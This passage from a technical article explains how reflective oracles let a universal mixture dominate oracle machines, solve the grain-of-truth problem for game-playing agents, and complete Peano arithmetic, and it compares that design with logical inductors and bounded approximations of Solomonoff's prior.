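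Kusum shows that $\xi^O$ also learns partial patterns, such as even-numbered bits that repeat the bit before them. One hypothesis copies $\xi^O$'s predictions for the odd-numbered bits and gives each repetition probability 1. A machine with the oracle can compute these predictions, so $\xi^O$ dominates the hypothesis. Both have the same loss on the odd-numbered bits, so dominance bounds $\xi^O$'s total loss on the repetitions. If the rule takes 200 bits to describe, this loss is at most 200 bits plus a constant, even if no machine could have generated the odd-numbered bits. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for this kind of bound, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov ruled out for $M_{\text{norm}}$.

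### Agents that meet their equals

The oracle also removes the problem with ties. To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, an agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(h\alpha)-V(h\beta)+1}{2},$$

where the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether this probability is above one half. If the values are 0.62 and 0.58, the probability is 0.52, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good.

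A machine with the same oracle can therefore follow the best response to any environment in the class. Together with the dominating mixture, this solves the grain-of-truth problem. The policies such a machine can follow include every computable policy and the best response to the mixture itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, states the result for every lower semicomputable prior over the class. An agent with such a prior gives positive weight to an environment that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

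Matching pennies no longer leads to a contradiction, because the players don't have to break ties in a fixed way. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players know the repeated game but not each other's strategies, their play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that learning fails if small random real numbers are added to the rewards, because exact ties then have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the countable class excludes such arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can complete the machines' outputs so that the values of two actions are exactly equal.

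Even with a grain of truth, players who also have to learn the game can forever fail to play best responses to each other. Leike and colleagues construct dogmatic priors under which the player who wants the coins to match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads and so loses two thirds of the rounds. The losing player could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, but its prior leads it to expect a permanent loss of reward if it stops showing heads.

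Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again, so it keeps exploring. If all players use Thompson sampling, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ the probability that each player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response tends to 1. This result holds in every computable game, even if the players do not know at first that other players exist.

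An agent can also use a reflective oracle to predict itself. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. In each round it chooses the best current action given those predictions. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but did not construct a class with this property. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form one.

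All these results require the players to share one oracle. Two reflective oracles can complete the same non-halting machine differently, so players who use different oracles may misjudge each other. Wyeth and colleagues find a common oracle hard to justify for separate people, but suggest it may be reasonable for people who share a culture. The requirement is less of a problem for a self-predicting agent, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world.

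### A reflective oracle completes arithmetic

Suppose we ask the oracle whether an ordinary program $\varphi_e$, which has 0/1 outputs and uses neither coins nor the oracle, outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability above one half. If $\varphi_e$ outputs 1, that probability is 1, so the oracle must answer 1; if $\varphi_e$ outputs 0, it must answer 0. If $\varphi_e$ runs forever, the oracle may give either answer.

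We ask this once for each pair $\langle e,x\rangle$ and record the answers. The answers agree with the universal partial predicate $u$ wherever $u$ is defined, so they form a total extension of $u$. Every run gives such an extension, but it may differ between runs because the oracle may choose some answers at random.

A machine can use such answers to print a completion of PA with probability 1, because the earlier translation turns total extensions of $u$ into completions.

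The machine's measure belongs to the oracle's class, so $\xi^O$ dominates it. If the machine's description is 5,000 bits long, $\xi^O$ gives the completions weight at least $2^{-5000}$, while $M$ gives them zero, so $M$ does not dominate $\xi^O$. A logical inductor's limit $P_\infty$ has the same advantage over $M$, but there it comes from trading, whereas for $\xi^O$ it comes from the reflective oracle having to supply a bit even for programs that never halt.

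Conversely, every completion of PA can supply a reflective oracle. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) explains that a completion can compute an infinite path through any infinite computable binary tree. The partial oracles in Leike and colleagues' search, written as bits, form such a tree. Every infinite path converges to a reflective oracle, and the answers at stage $k$ are within $2^{-k}$ of their limits. So a machine with a completion can calculate the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle to any accuracy, and then toss coins to answer questions.

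The Jockusch–Soare theorem therefore implies that no coin-tossing program can act as a reflective oracle. *Kolmogorov complexity and the Recursion Theorem* (2009) shows that completing PA is as hard as producing, for every $n$, a string of exactly $n$ bits that no program shorter than $n$ bits prints. Coin tosses come within a few bits of this complexity for most $n$, but the probability that they reach it for every $n$ is zero. A machine with a reflective oracle can produce such a string for every $n$ with probability 1.

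A reflective oracle does not necessarily solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method for deciding halting works with every reflective oracle. This is consistent with the fact that some completions of PA do not compute the halting problem, which *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* also notes. But Levin's theorem implies that every completion of PA sampled from the oracle has infinite mutual information with Ω, so the Independence Postulate rules out a physical reflective oracle.

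The oracle determines which individual completions get positive weight. If it is limit-computable, so is every measure in its class, and true arithmetic therefore gets weight zero. But Wyeth and colleagues show that every measure is in the class of some reflective oracle. They start with a machine that never halts, so the oracle can assign it any output probabilities, and choose those of the given measure. The fixed-point argument then shows that the remaining answers can be made consistent. If the given measure puts all its probability on true arithmetic, $\xi^O$ gives true arithmetic positive weight. That oracle's answers encode arithmetic truth, so no program with an oracle at any finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy can compute it.

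### What each design costs

Someone who wants the benefits of a universal prior can approximate $M$, use a logical inductor, or define an agent with a reflective oracle.

| | Bounded approximation of $M$ | Logical inductor | Mixture $\xi^O$ over oracle machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a program can compute | Every prediction | Every day's prices | At best, estimates with no known error |
| What it dominates | The hypotheses it includes | $M$, but only in the limit | $M$ and every machine with the same oracle |
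| Weight of the completions of PA | Zero | Positive in the limit | Positive |

For ordinary sequence prediction, approximating $M$ is the only one of these designs with a practical version. The approximation's regret bound covers only hypotheses within its limits on length and running time. For unproved mathematics, a logical inductor has stronger guarantees, because it learns relations between sentences before the search can prove them. However, Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long this takes, and their algorithm does not make decisions, even about which questions to work on next.

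A mixture over oracle machines suits a theory of agents that predict one another, because it contains both its own predictions and the best responses to them. Nobody can run such an agent exactly. If we stop the search for the oracle by a computable rule, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore fails to predict some computable sequence. Two agents that stop their searches at different points may also get different answers about the same machine, in which case they no longer share the oracle that their grain of truth depends on.
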